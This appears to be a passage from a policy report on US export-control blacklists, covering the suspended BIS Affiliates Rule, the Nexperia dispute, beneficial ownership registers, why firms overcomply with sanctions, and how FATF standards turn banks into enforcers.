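The rule also added Red Flag 29, which applies when a seller knows that a customer has a listed owner but cannot determine the owner's share. Suppose the distributor reads in a newspaper that a listed AI developer has invested in Firm A, but cannot find out how much. Before shipping, it would have to establish the percentage, find a licence exception or apply for a licence. The application would name the listed owner, describe the distributor's enquiries and explain why they failed. If BIS found that the share was below half,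 it would return the application and the sale could go ahead, as long as no other licence requirement applied.

A share known to be under 50% would not settle the matter either, because BIS also treats a significant minority stake or shared directors as a red flag. BIS did not explain how much enquiry is enough. Lawyers at ArentFox Schiff hoped, in *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*, that a small exporter could submit the results of an internet search and point out that it lacks the resources of the US government. Applying for a licence also takes time, and Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks Across Industries* (2026) describes the licensing backlog at BIS as the longest in over 30 years. A distributor with other customers waiting may turn Firm A down rather than apply.

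A seller that doesn't ask who owns a customer may avoid Red Flag 29, which applies only if the seller knows about a listed owner. But it would be just as liable if a listed party turned out to own half the customer, and BIS would consider its ignorance only when setting the penalty.

Estimates of how many companies the rule would add come mainly from businesses that sell ownership data and stand to gain from the rule. WireScreen (2025) counted more than 20,000 Chinese companies, compared with about 1,300 Chinese parties on the list. Its total included companies that had closed or lost their registration, and only about a third of the listed companies had an active subsidiary above the threshold. Sayari's *BIS50* (2025) put the worldwide number in the tens of thousands. Before the rule came out, Kharon found thousands of subsidiaries in nearly 100 jurisdictions, against 3,396 listed parties.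 Several hundred of those subsidiaries were in places that exporters consider low-risk, such as Switzerland, Japan and the EU.

BIS expected only about 200 extra licence applications a year from extending the two lists, 170 of them because of the Entity List. If the extension covers 20,000 companies, that would be about one application a year for every 100. BIS did not explain the figure, but many of these companies probably never buy American goods, and some sellers would refuse a sale rather than apply for a licence.

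The rule was in force for six weeks. On 30 October 2025 the United States announced a one-year pause as part of a trade deal, in which China agreed to suspend new export controls on rare earths for the same period. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally suspended the rule on 10 November. Egan, Fisch and colleagues point out in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* that the suspension covered companies with listed owners from every country, although the deal was only with China. The rule was due to return automatically on 10 November 2026, but days before that BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. BIS has not yet responded to the public comments on the original rule.

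For now, the 50 percent rule does not require the distributor to get a licence to sell to Firm A, even if a listed developer owns all of the firm. The distributor still needs a licence because the order sends advanced chips to Malaysia. A distributor that builds its compliance system around the current law could have to rebuild it in January.

### Nexperia

The Affiliates Rule's best-known early effect was on Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes basic chips for cars and consumer electronics. Nexperia employs about 14,000 people and does much of its assembly in China. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, was already on the Entity List, so Nexperia was covered as soon as the rule took effect.

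Dutch officials had known for months that this might happen. In June 2025, American officials told them that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, would almost certainly "have to be replaced to qualify for the exemption", according to minutes in a court document quoted by CNN. Zhang had resisted changes that would have made Nexperia count as fully Dutch. The government took powers over the company on 30 September, one day after BIS issued the rule (van Gerven, *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia*, 2025), using a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods. In a separate case brought by company officials, an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang and placed all but one of the shares under an administrator.

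China responded on 4 October by restricting exports of parts that Nexperia and its subcontractors made there, the electronics news site Evertiq (2025) reported. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, after talks with Chinese officials, but the company had already split. When the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered a full investigation in February 2026, it found that the rift between the Chinese and other divisions had severely disrupted production and put deliveries at risk (*Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*).

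The Affiliates Rule was only part of the cause. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) attributes the ministers' order to improper transfers of money, technology and other assets by Zhang, the chief executive. The minister denied acting under foreign pressure. The court's reasons included Zhang's instruction to buy $200 million of silicon wafers from another of his companies when Nexperia needed about a third of that amount, according to Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025). The court also found signs that Zhang had changed the company's strategy because of the coming sanctions. The prospect of the rule seems to have worsened a dispute that began in 2023.

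A year after the rule's suspension, the dispute continues. Nexperia is suing Wingtech and others for an estimated $2 billion (Evertiq, *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages*, 2026). On 11 November 2026, the court ordered Wingtech not to interfere in the business (Reuters, *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight*, 2026). Wingtech said that it would appeal and that the ruling had no effect in China (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026).

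The case also shows the difference between ownership and control. The court took away Wingtech's votes, but its subsidiary, Yuching Holding, still owns the shares. Wingtech has therefore lost much of its control over Nexperia, but a test based on ownership alone would probably still cover Nexperia. The court's officials are looking for investors in a majority or minority stake, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Only a sale of more than half the shares would take Wingtech below the threshold.

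### Where ownership data come from

Wingtech's ownership of Nexperia was public knowledge. For a small private company like Firm A, the distributor would usually start with the local company register, which may name the shareholders but not the people behind them. Many governments have therefore set up beneficial ownership registers, partly to meet FATF standards. These record the people who ultimately own or control a company.

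These registers are poorly suited to applying the 50 percent rules. Most require a company to report only people who hold about a quarter of its shares or more. Britain's threshold is more than 25%, so if Firm A were British, its register entry might include the listed owner with 30% but not the one with 25%. Three listed owners with 20%, 20% and 15% might not appear at all, although OFAC would combine their shares to get 55%. The registers also focus on individuals, whereas many parties on the Entity List are companies, so a listed company in the middle of an ownership chain may be missing.

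The United States has largely stopped collecting information on who owns companies. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report their owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau. FinCEN expected about 32 million companies to report in the first year, 2024, but in March 2025 it exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business there still have to report, which FinCEN estimated at around 12,000 a year. They do not have to report American owners. The database was never open to the public, so a chip distributor could not have used it to check a customer. But the exemption still helps a listed party that buys through a Delaware company, particularly since the Affiliates Rule covers only foreign companies.

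In the EU, a 2018 directive opened beneficial ownership registers to everyone. The Court of Justice struck down that provision in November 2022, in a case against Luxembourg's register, and several countries closed theirs to the public within days. A 2024 directive gives access to people with a "legitimate interest", and presumes that journalists and civil society groups working on financial crime have one. Member states had until July 2026 to write these rules into national law. Someone about to do business with a company can also qualify if they want to rule out a link to money laundering. A distributor might get access that way, but the directive was not written for export controls, and the distributor may have to apply separately in each country.

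Britain has had a free public register of "people with significant control" of companies since 2016. For years Companies House, which runs it, published what companies filed without checking that the people existed. Identity checks became compulsory for new directors and controlling owners on 18 November 2025, and existing ones had a one-year transition period. A check can establish that the person in the register is real, but not that they own the shares themselves rather than standing in for someone who is paying them.

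China matters most for technology blacklists, but its ownership data has become harder for foreigners to get. The public company register lists the shareholders of many private companies, and Chinese data firms such as Qichacha and Tianyancha use it to make ownership charts. In 2022 and 2023, several of these services restricted access from abroad. Companies in China began filing beneficial ownership information in November 2024, but the public cannot search the filings. Parker Poe warns that China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law and EU data protection law may bar companies from collecting the ownership details that BIS wants.

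Most large exporters buy ownership information from companies such as Kharon, Sayari and WireScreen, which combine registers, stock exchange filings and other records from many countries. These databases can reveal a subsidiary that name screening would miss, but they depend on the same registers, and their ownership charts may be months out of date. Parker Poe claims that no commercial tool can add up the shares of owners who are on different lists. WireScreen says that its own count included combined ownership, so this may be changing. If the records are incomplete, the distributor has to ask the customer for a chart and supporting documents, which Firm A can usually provide if it is honest, though a dishonest firm can produce similar ones.

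### Buying an anonymous company

Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how easily someone can get a company that cannot be traced to them, in field experiments reported in their book *Global Shell Games* (2014). They posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 firms that set up companies for clients, in over 180 countries. Each email asked about forming a company and said the sender wanted confidentiality. FATF standards require such firms to establish who the real owner is.

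The researchers varied the emails at random. In the baseline version, the consultant came from a small, rich country with little corruption. Other versions suggested a risk of corruption or terrorist financing, mentioned the international standards or the penalties for breaking them, or offered extra money to avoid the paperwork. They then recorded whether each firm replied and whether it asked for certified identity documents, weaker proof of identity, or no proof at all.

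Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% did not ask for any documents at all. Firms in well-known tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Telling firms about the rules did not make them more likely to comply, even when the email mentioned penalties. Offering extra money made them less likely to ask for certified documents. Firms were more careful with customers who might be connected to terrorism. Fewer firms replied to customers who looked corrupt, but those that did were less likely to demand certified documents than in the baseline.

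The experiments measured only answers to a first enquiry, and some firms would probably have asked for documents later. Others may have ignored the email because they were suspicious, which would make the market look more careless than it is. The emails also predate Britain's identity checks and many of the newer registers. Still, a listed developer needs only one careless provider and can email as many as it likes. The finding about tax havens also counts against the common due diligence shortcut of treating a company from the British Virgin Islands as suspicious and one from Delaware as safe.

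Researchers have some evidence on whether registers change behaviour, mostly from property. *The Impact of Beneficial Ownership Transparency on Illicit Purchases of U.S. Property* (2022), by Matthew Collin, Florian Hollenbach and David Szakonyi, studied American orders that made title insurers in certain areas report the owners behind companies that bought expensive homes without a mortgage. It found no clear fall in such purchases. But *The End of Londongrad?* (2023), by the same researchers, found that after a British law made foreign companies with property in the country register their owners, purchases by companies from tax havens fell compared with those by other foreign companies.

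The British register was public and a company that ignored it could not easily sell its property, while the American reports went only to the government and officials did little to verify them. That may explain the difference, although Britain introduced its register just after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when many buyers had other reasons to stay away. A register with slow checks might also have less effect on chip buyers than on property investors, because a chip buyer needs a company for only one purchase and can then abandon it.

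### Privacy

The 2022 Court of Justice ruling rested on the rights to private life and data protection. Anyone with an internet connection could look up an owner, learn something about that person's wealth and investments, and keep or share the information. Owners had complained of a risk of kidnapping and extortion. The court accepted that fighting money laundering was a legitimate aim but did not consider it strictly necessary to give the general public access.

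This is a weak argument against collecting ownership data, since the ruling left governments and banks free to use the registers. It is a stronger argument against publishing everything, because most of the people in a register have no connection to any blacklist. But closing registers also makes enforcement harder. Journalists and campaigners find false entries that officials miss, and a Malaysian distributor or a freight forwarder has no special access to a European register, although the law may hold it responsible for knowing what the register contains.

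Lithuania's financial crime agency partly solves this problem by deciding which companies listed people own or control and publishing the companies' names. A distributor can then screen against the agency's list without seeing anyone else's shareholdings, and a company that disagrees can challenge the agency's decision. To do the same, the United States would have to assess thousands of companies abroad, many of them in China, and keep up with every sale of shares. BIS has said it may publish guidance on some of the companies the Affiliates Rule covers, but that exporters would remain responsible for finding the rest.

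## Why firms refuse more than the law requires

A seller that has to find every listed owner behind a customer can avoid that work by refusing the sale. It loses some revenue, but sanctions and export laws seldom punish a refusal. In theory, a company that cared only about lawful profit would make every legal sale and no illegal ones. Verdier examines why so many companies refuse far more sales than the law requires.

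### Three forms of overcompliance

Verdier describes three forms of overcompliance with sanctions: firms refuse dealings the rules don't prohibit, avoid people the rules don't target, or follow rules that don't bind them.

Some firms treat a partial restriction as a full ban. An American order of November 2020 barred US persons from trading the public securities of "Communist Chinese military companies", and the electronics maker Xiaomi was among those named. Turner (2025) recounts in *A Private-Sector Perspective on the Sanctions–Industrial Complex* that some American and foreign firms also ended other business with the named companies, which the order did not require. Xiaomi sued, and the Biden administration later removed it from the list.

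Other firms refuse customers the law does not target. According to Turner, banks in Dubai, Hong Kong or Singapore may refuse to open an account solely because the applicant has a Syrian or Iranian passport, although the US embargoes did not apply to Syrians and Iranians living outside those countries.

Firms may also follow rules that do not bind them. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, India's Tata Steel and China's Sinopec cut back their Russian business, although neither country had imposed sanctions. Firms often combine the three forms of overcompliance.

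### Verdier's six causes

Legal uncertainty is the most obvious cause. Verdier describes a joint venture in Russia that is partly owned by an American equipment maker and run by an American chief executive. As a Russian company, the venture can legally sell to listed Russian customers, but its chief executive cannot legally take part in those sales. She could try to leave them to a colleague, but OFAC might not believe that the person running a company had no part in its contracts. Several American companies in Russia avoided such questions by leaving the country.

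Even a firm that reads the rules correctly cannot be sure how they will be enforced, because officials may read them more broadly, as Federal Express discovered. The foreign banks that removed names from payment messages argued, without success, that they had already checked the payments and only wanted to avoid needless delays in New York. Some firms have also promised to do more than the law requires. In a 2012 settlement with US prosecutors, HSBC agreed to screen against OFAC's lists in every country and currency, including in affiliates that US sanctions did not otherwise bind.

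Firms also anticipate new restrictions. Many avoided Russian banks that the United States had not listed but might soon. The suspended Affiliates Rule gives chip distributors a similar reason for caution. A sale to a listed company's subsidiary may be lawful today, but if delivery is due in February 2027, the rule may be back in force by then.

A fourth cause is that several countries' rules can apply to the same transaction. An international bank usually follows the strictest, so a customer whom only one government restricts may lose its account everywhere. The United States also threatens foreign firms with secondary sanctions, which punish them for dealing with a target even when no American is involved. Under a 2020 law on Hong Kong, for example, a foreign bank can lose access to the US financial system for significant dealings with certain sanctioned officials. Turner notes that the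 Treasury had not named any such bank by November 2024. (Blocking statutes, which forbid firms to obey another country's sanctions, can make matters worse if a firm leaves the whole market to hide its reason.)

The cost of compliance can also lead firms to refuse lawful business. William Reinsch, a former trade lobbyist, describes one case in *Methinks Thou Dost Comply Too Much*, a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS. A company he represented had many OFAC licences for humanitarian trade with Iran but found it increasingly hard to get financing. The banks thought that sorting permitted transactions from prohibited ones was too much work for the money they would earn.

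The last cause is reputation. By one prominent count, more than 1,200 companies left Russia after the invasion, including McDonald's and Chanel. Sanctions did not require many of these departures, so clearer rules would probably not have prevented them.

### The arithmetic of a refusal

Verdier suggests that firms compare what they would earn from a transaction with the penalty they might face, multiplied by the chance of incurring it. Adding the cost of due diligence gives a simple rule. A firm should serve a customer only if

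M > C + p × F,

where M is the profit margin before these costs, C is the cost of enquiry, p is the chance that the sale leads to a penalised violation, and F is the penalty.

Suppose a small company's bank account would earn the bank $4,000 but cost $6,000 to vet. The bank would refuse the account because it would lose $2,000, even if the customer were certain to be innocent and the penalty were zero.

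Now suppose that a chip order would earn a distributor $50 million. Vetting costs $0.5 million, and there is a 5% chance of a $300 million penalty. The expected cost is

$0.5 million + 0.05 × $300 million = $15.5 million.

The distributor goes ahead and expects to make $34.5 million. It would still go ahead if the chance of a penalty were 16%.

The 5% is the chance of a penalty, and the chance of a violation may be much higher. If officials catch and punish only one violation in ten, a 5% chance of a penalty means a 50% chance that the chips are going to a listed party. The distributor's expected profit is the same as if officials punished every violation, but the sale is far more likely to supply a party the blacklist is meant to cut off.

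More enquiry might not help the distributor either. If an investigation always revealed the truth, the distributor would have to give up its $50 million margin half the time, an average loss of $25 million. It would save only $15 million in expected penalties, so even a free investigation would leave it $10 million worse off.

If officials caught every violation, however, a 5% chance of a penalty would mean a 5% chance of a violation. On average, the investigation would then save the distributor $15 million and lose it $2.5 million in margin, so it would be worth paying up to $12.5 million for.

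The formula therefore predicts that firms will refuse too many low-margin customers, and that they will check high-margin ones too little when detection is unlikely. The legal definition of knowledge partly counters the incentive to check too little, but officials still have to discover the sale.

The penalties in these examples are invented, and real ones are often small. In *Sanctions, reputational losses and salience*, Berkowitz, Lezama and Nackley (2026) found that OFAC penalties against publicly traded financial companies between 2003 and 2023 averaged 0.07% of the company's market value. In 2022, OFAC fined ten financial companies an average of $3.3 million, and nine of the ten fines were below $750,000.

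Berkowitz and colleagues estimate that the average US financial company spent $11.1 million that year on complying with sanctions and overlapping rules, such as those against money laundering. They divided total spending by 4,136 insured institutions. Divided the same way, the ten fines come to about $8,000 per institution. The spending estimate is rough, and companies would need to spend much of the money on the other rules anyway, but the average fine per institution still seems far too small to explain the caution.

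One explanation is that banks fear rare but enormous penalties. In the years before the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran took effect, US agencies collected more than $15 billion from financial institutions over dealings with Iran, Cuba, Sudan and other embargoed countries. BNP Paribas alone paid $8.9 billion, and a compliance officer is likely to remember that case better than nine fines below $750,000.

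A penalty can also damage a company's reputation. Berkowitz and colleagues looked at 77 penalty announcements and measured how much market value the companies lost beyond their legal costs. They used Google searches for "OFAC" to measure public attention. When attention was high, companies with above-median penalties lost 1.1 times the penalty over one trading day and 6.2 times over nine. The study found no such loss when attention was low.

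These losses could change the decision on the chip order. A reputational loss of 6.2 times the penalty would raise the total cost of being caught from $300 million to $2.16 billion. With a 5% chance of being caught, the expected cost would be $108 million, and the distributor would refuse. That multiple may not apply to a chip distributor, since it comes from financial companies and mostly from much smaller fines.

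### How vague rules cause both errors

Besides deciding whether to accept a particular customer, a firm has to choose a general level of caution, often without knowing what officials will consider sufficient, as with the Affiliates Rule.

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, worked out what a profit-seeking firm would do when it is unsure what the law requires. They wrote the paper for the US Federal Trade Commission and published the argument as a journal article in 1986. The argument concerns legal rules in general but fits blacklists well.

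Suppose that a distributor has to choose how many doubtful orders, x, to accept in a year. The orders bring it a benefit B(x) and cause other people a harm H(x). Officials later decide how many orders were too many. If the distributor accepted more than that, it pays for the entire harm. It does not know the limit in advance, only the chance p(x) of having exceeded it. Its expected profit is

B(x) − p(x) × H(x).

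The best number of orders for society is the one at which an extra order would bring as much benefit as harm. Suppose that the total harm at that point is $10 million, an extra order would add $1 million of benefit and $1 million of harm, and the distributor has a 40% chance of liability. If the extra order raises that chance by 2 percentage points, the distributor's expected cost rises by about

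0.40 × $1 million + 0.02 × $10 million = $0.6 million.

The order earns $1 million, so the distributor accepts it and goes beyond the best number. But if the extra order raises the chance of liability by 10 percentage points, the cost is

0.40 × $1 million + 0.10 × $10 million = $1.4 million.

The distributor now refuses the order, and would probably have refused some earlier ones too.

The same vague rule can produce undercompliance or overcompliance. The distributor may escape punishment, so it ignores part of the harm. But each order it refuses reduces its chance of having to pay for all the others, which can lead to overcompliance even if officials are equally likely to set the limit too high or too low.

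Whether firms overcomply depends heavily on the penalty for a slight violation. If the distributor had to pay only for the harm above the permitted level, going slightly over would cost almost nothing, and Calfee and Craswell show that firms would then only undercomply. Sanctions law is harsher on small mistakes. Its maximum civil fine is never less than a fixed sum, so a payment of a few hundred dollars can bring a fine many times its size. However, OFAC usually imposes lower fines for violations it does not consider egregious.

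The model assumes that firms care only about average profit. Firms that also dislike risk will be more cautious, as Calfee and Craswell show in an appendix. In a later paper, *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov (2017) found that greater uncertainty hurts firms when enforcement concentrates on the larger departures from a rule. But whether a given blacklist produces more overcompliance or undercompliance depends on quantities nobody has measured well, particularly how quickly the chance of a penalty rises as a firm takes more risk.

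### Penalties and third countries' trade

If fear of penalties causes overcompliance, the effect should be visible in trade. Evidence is scarce, partly because few governments put much effort into enforcing sanctions. Early and Peterson (2021), in *Does Punishing Sanctions Busters Work?*, wrote that no earlier empirical study had examined how particular enforcement policies affect private firms' behaviour.

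In their next study, *The Enforcement of U.S. Economic Sanctions and Global De-risking Behavior*, Early and Peterson (2024) looked beyond American companies. They used data from 2003 to 2015 on pairs of countries, each with one country under US sanctions and one third country, such as Iran and Japan. They tested whether trade within a pair fell when the United States imposed more or heavier penalties for breaking its sanctions.

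Trade between two countries fell even when the penalised firms came from neither country. For example, a fine on a French bank could precede a fall in trade between Japan and Iran. This is what one would expect if firms learn from other firms' penalties. The fall was statistically significant, meaning the pattern was unlikely to arise by chance, but it may have been large or small.

The study shows a correlation, and other factors may have caused both the penalties and the fall in trade. The United States tends to punish violations more when it is also increasing other pressure on a country. During those years it was tightening its sanctions on Iran and urging allies to do the same. Statistical controls can account for some of this, but private diplomatic pressure is hard to measure.

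Some of the lost trade may also have been illegal. A Japanese exporter that sold American components to Iran, or took payment in dollars through New York, could have been breaking US law. If a penalty elsewhere made it stop, the enforcement worked as intended. The trade figures do not distinguish such cases from overcompliance.

*Sanctions and Third-party Compliance with US Foreign Policy Preferences* (2021) examined trade in dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses and include much of what technology blacklists control. It found that third countries exported fewer such goods to a sanctioned country when the sanctions were relevant to them. Again, some of the fall may reflect cooperation between governments or the exporting countries' own laws.

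Other suppliers can also replace the ones that leave. Turner describes how Russian importers now buy many goods through Central Asia, and how Venezuela's trade with China, Russia and Turkey is thought to have grown after the US sanctions of 2015. Some firms in third countries may become more cautious while others take over their customers, so total trade with the target can recover even though many firms overcomply.

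### Is overcompliance a fault?

Verdier is less sure than many writers that overcompliance is a problem to solve. A firm cannot investigate every customer in depth, so it relies on rough indicators such as nationality. These lead to mistakes, but using them may still be the most profitable choice given the information the firm has.

Governments may also have good reasons to leave rules vague. Detailed guidance takes staff time, and it shows evaders how to stay just within the law, as a listed owner can by selling down to 49%. Vague rules let officials act against schemes that they did not foresee. Firms can still pay for legal advice on valuable transactions, so the most important lawful trade can continue. (Verdier also offers a less flattering explanation, that agencies may favour vague rules because lawyers and compliance consultants profit from them.)

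The point about evasion is sound, but the formula suggests that vague rules do not deter the right people. More uncertainty raises the cost of checking every customer, and small customers lose service first. An honest customer with a $4,000 account is not worth that cost, while a dishonest buyer with a $50 million margin to offer is still worth serving and can supply plenty of documents.

Smith, a former senior adviser at OFAC, and Poplin argue in *Keeping Sanctions “Smart”* that overcompliance makes sanctions less useful for bargaining. The United States often imposes sanctions to make a government change its behaviour, so it has to be able to increase the pressure gradually and remove it as a reward. If firms all leave at once, the initial pressure is greater than intended, and the promised reward is worth little if they will not come back. John Bolton, a former US national security adviser,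 disagrees, arguing that broad embargoes work better because they leave less room for creative interpretation.

Iran is the best example of firms staying away after sanctions are eased. The nuclear deal lifted many US secondary sanctions, and in May 2016 Secretary of State John Kerry met representatives of large European banks to encourage them to do business with the country. Few agreed. Many US restrictions remained, and some of the banks had signed settlements that barred them from taking on high-risk business. Two years later, the United States left the deal and reimposed the sanctions. The banks' caution had been prudent, but it had also made the deal less valuable to Iran.

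The Entity List serves mainly to deny equipment, so bargaining matters less there, but it still matters. If American suppliers keep refusing to sell to the subsidiaries that the suspended Affiliates Rule would cover, China gets less from its trade deal than the suspension was meant to provide.

Verdier also warns against applying criticism of money-laundering controls to sanctions. Refusing a customer who has no connection to crime does nothing to stop money laundering. But many sanctions are meant to hurt a country's economy, so refusals that go further than the law requires may still serve their purpose. This argument makes more sense for sanctions on Russian energy or mining than for a technology blacklist that names particular firms, because turning away Firm A when it is honest does not reduce the number of chips a listed developer can get.

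The strongest objection is that overcompliance extends the harm of sanctions to people whom they do not target, and sometimes to whole populations. Alena Douhan, then the UN Human Rights Council's special rapporteur on unilateral sanctions (those that states impose without the Security Council), argued this in *Secondary sanctions, civil and criminal penalties for circumvention of sanctions regimes* (2022). She cited a Portuguese bank that reportedly declined to process Venezuela's payments for vital medicines.

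Douhan also pointed out that a humanitarian shipment usually needs a manufacturer, a bank and a carrier, among others, and that any of them can stop it. If every order needs four firms, and each firm independently accepts 90% of lawful orders, about 66% of lawful orders get through.

Douhan's report warrants caution. The governments that responded were those of Belarus, Cuba, Iran, Russia, Syria and Zimbabwe, all targets of sanctions. She also heard from charities, companies and academics, but some information about specific cases reached her only informally, which makes it hard to check. She considers most unilateral sanctions illegal, and Verdier replies that a critic who rejects the sanctions themselves has little reason to distinguish compliance from overcompliance.

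People who accept the sanctions can still object when banks block payments for medicine. US law exempts humanitarian donations, and OFAC licenses many sales of food and medicine, so a bank that refuses these payments is also working against American policy. Reinsch and Turner, neither of whom opposes sanctions in principle, report the same pattern.

The size of the harm is much less certain. *The Human Consequences of Economic Sanctions*, a survey of research on living standards, counts 30 studies that found negative effects on outcomes such as income, poverty and mortality. A rise in mortality could come from the sanctions themselves, firms' extra refusals or both, so these studies do not measure overcompliance alone.

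Joy Gordon of Loyola University Chicago argues in *Legality, Legitimacy, and Accountability* (2025) that governments have many ways to avoid responsibility for the effects of their sanctions, and that few institutions can hold them to account. Relying on private firms makes it easier to avoid responsibility. After the Taliban took over Afghanistan in 2021, banks cited US sanctions when they refused to handle aid payments, which delayed the aid. The US government could reply that its sanctions did not cover the country as a whole.

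A government's responsibility for refusals depends partly on whether it could have foreseen them. American officials were reportedly surprised by how quickly companies left Russia in 2022, and many of those companies were protecting their reputations. But a government that combines strict liability with unclear rules, and has seen banks refuse humanitarian payments for years, can foresee further refusals. Verdier largely agrees about this kind of harm. Neither the bank nor the officials who write the rules suffer this harm, so both have too little reason to prevent it.

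In December 2022, OFAC issued general licences that allow humanitarian transactions under many sanctions programmes without an individual application. It also told banks that they could reasonably rely on information they already had from ordinary business, unless they knew or had reason to know that a transaction was not covered by the licences. This lowers the chance of a penalty and the cost of checking. Verdier expects only a modest effect, because the licences permit payments but do not require banks to make them, and many payments are too small to be profitable.

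The same is true of the $4,000 account. Removing all legal risk would not make it profitable if vetting still cost $6,000. The bank would accept the customer only if vetting became at least $2,000 cheaper or somebody else paid the difference. Verdier suggests that governments could subsidise due diligence for humanitarian payments.

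## How governments made banks into enforcers

Banks had compliance departments and detailed customer files long before governments began to blacklist technology firms. They had set these up mainly to comply with rules against money laundering, most of which follow standards set by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body. FATF has no founding treaty and cannot fine anyone, yet more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. Some proposals for international AI rules are modeled partly on it.

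The G7 countries set up FATF in 1989 because they were worried about drug money (de Koker and Casanovas 2024, *‘De-Risking’, De-Banking and Denials of Bank Services*). FATF issued 40 recommendations the next year. Governments added terrorist financing to its work in 2001 and the financing of weapons proliferation in 2012.

### From Paris to the customer

FATF's standards reach bank customers through a chain of institutions. Suppose that a trading company in Myanmar wants an account at a bank in London:

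1. FATF keeps Myanmar on its black list and calls for enhanced due diligence in proportion to the risk.
2. British regulations turn that call into a legal duty. As HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) explains, they refer directly to FATF's list, so a change to the list changes what British banks must do without any new legislation.
3. The Financial Conduct Authority supervises the bank and can fine it for weak controls, as it fined Starling.
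4. The bank's compliance department decides which documents to ask for and who has to approve the account.
5. The company produces the documents, or the bank turns it away.

FATF also asks countries not to disrupt humanitarian payments, charities' work or family remittances to Myanmar. But the bank pays for the extra checks and is held responsible for any mistake, so it can end up refusing a payment even though FATF called only for proportionate checks.

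### The recommendations behind screening

Recommendation 10 requires customer due diligence. According to De Koker and Casanovas, the standards require a bank to verify who the customer is, find the beneficial owner, build a profile of the customer's expected business and risk, and watch for transactions that do not fit the profile. The bank checks the customer against sanctions lists while building the profile, and reports suspicious transactions to the national financial intelligence unit, which collects such reports. Firm A's bank in Malaysia would therefore have much of the information that the chip distributor lacks, although bank secrecy usually prevents the bank from sharing it.

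FATF's Recommendation 16 requires cross-border payments to include the names of the payer and payee, so that every bank along the way can screen them. In June 2025, FATF agreed a stricter version that will also require an address and date of birth for many personal payments above 1,000 dollars or euros. A date of birth would help banks clear false alerts. Countries have until the end of 2030 to comply, according to *FATF Consultation on Payment Transparency Guidance* (2026), a news report on the draft guidance FATF opened for comment in June 2026.

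Recommendations 24 and 25 cover the beneficial owners of companies and trusts. FATF tightened them in 2022 and 2023 and added a definition of nominee shareholders and directors, who stand in for someone else.

FATF Recommendations 6 and 7 require countries to freeze the assets of listed parties without delay. Recommendation 6 applies to parties listed over terrorism, and Recommendation 7 to those the UN Security Council has listed over weapons of mass destruction, in connection with North Korea and Iran. Most of the measures on Iran had lapsed under the 2015 nuclear deal, but they returned on 27 September 2025, as FATF's *Re-application of UN Security Council Resolutions related to Iran* (2025) notes.

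The sanctions rules are stricter than the others. A bank may simplify its identity checks for a low-risk customer, but it must always check that customer against UN sanctions lists. Since 2020, banks have also had to assess the risk that someone will use them to evade proliferation sanctions.

None of this requires a Malaysian bank to refuse a Chinese chip designer on the US Entity List. Recommendation 7 relies on UN Security Council lists, and China can veto any addition to them. But a bank that already screens payments against those lists can load an American list into the same software at little extra cost.

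### Evaluations and lists

FATF checks on countries through mutual evaluations. Experts from other governments and international organisations review a country's laws and then visit. They rate its technical compliance with each of the 40 recommendations, and since 2013 they have also rated its effectiveness on 11 outcomes as high, substantial, moderate or low. The country can comment on the draft report before FATF's members adopt it. In the current round, whose first reports covered Belgium and Malaysia, countries receive a list of required actions with a three-year deadline, according to FATF (2026).

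FATF may put a country with serious failings on one of two public lists. Three countries are on the black list. FATF tells governments to take countermeasures against two of them, North Korea and Iran, such as ending correspondent relationships between their own banks and North Korean ones. For the third, Myanmar, it asks only for enhanced due diligence.

The grey list is for countries that have agreed to fix their problems under closer monitoring. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 jurisdictions in June, including Kuwait, Vietnam and the British Virgin Islands. Four left in October, including Monaco and Bulgaria, according to *International cooperation* (2026) from FIN-FSA, Finland's financial supervisor. FATF does not require extra checks on customers from grey-listed countries, and it warns banks against cutting off whole classes of customers.

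Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, explains why governments fear the grey list. International banks treat a listing as credible information about a country's risk. They move money elsewhere or make it more expensive for the country's banks and companies to do business. Countries compete for foreign capital, so their governments change the law to get off the list or avoid being added. Morse found that after FATF began listing countries, significantly more of them made terrorist financing a crime. In Thailand and the Philippines, industry groups as well as officials pushed for reform because they feared a listing.

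FATF can influence a bank through the bank's government, or it can publish a list and let the bank protect itself. Publishing a list needs no treaty, but it works only if banks react to the list or governments believe they will.

### How much money leaves a listed country

The best-known estimate comes from an International Monetary Fund staff working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*. Kida and Paetzold (2021) found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country joined the grey list. They used a machine-learning method that helps choose which other influences on capital flows to control for. *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, gives separate falls of about 3% of GDP for foreign direct investment, 2.9% for portfolio investment and 3.6% for other investment.

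A 2026 study for the Inter-American Development Bank, *Do Warnings Change Behavior*, found a smaller effect. One method compared countries just on either side of the listing cutoff, which should otherwise be similar. Inflows were 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points lower for the listed countries. After countries left the list, inflows recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss, which suggests that banks are slow to restore relationships.

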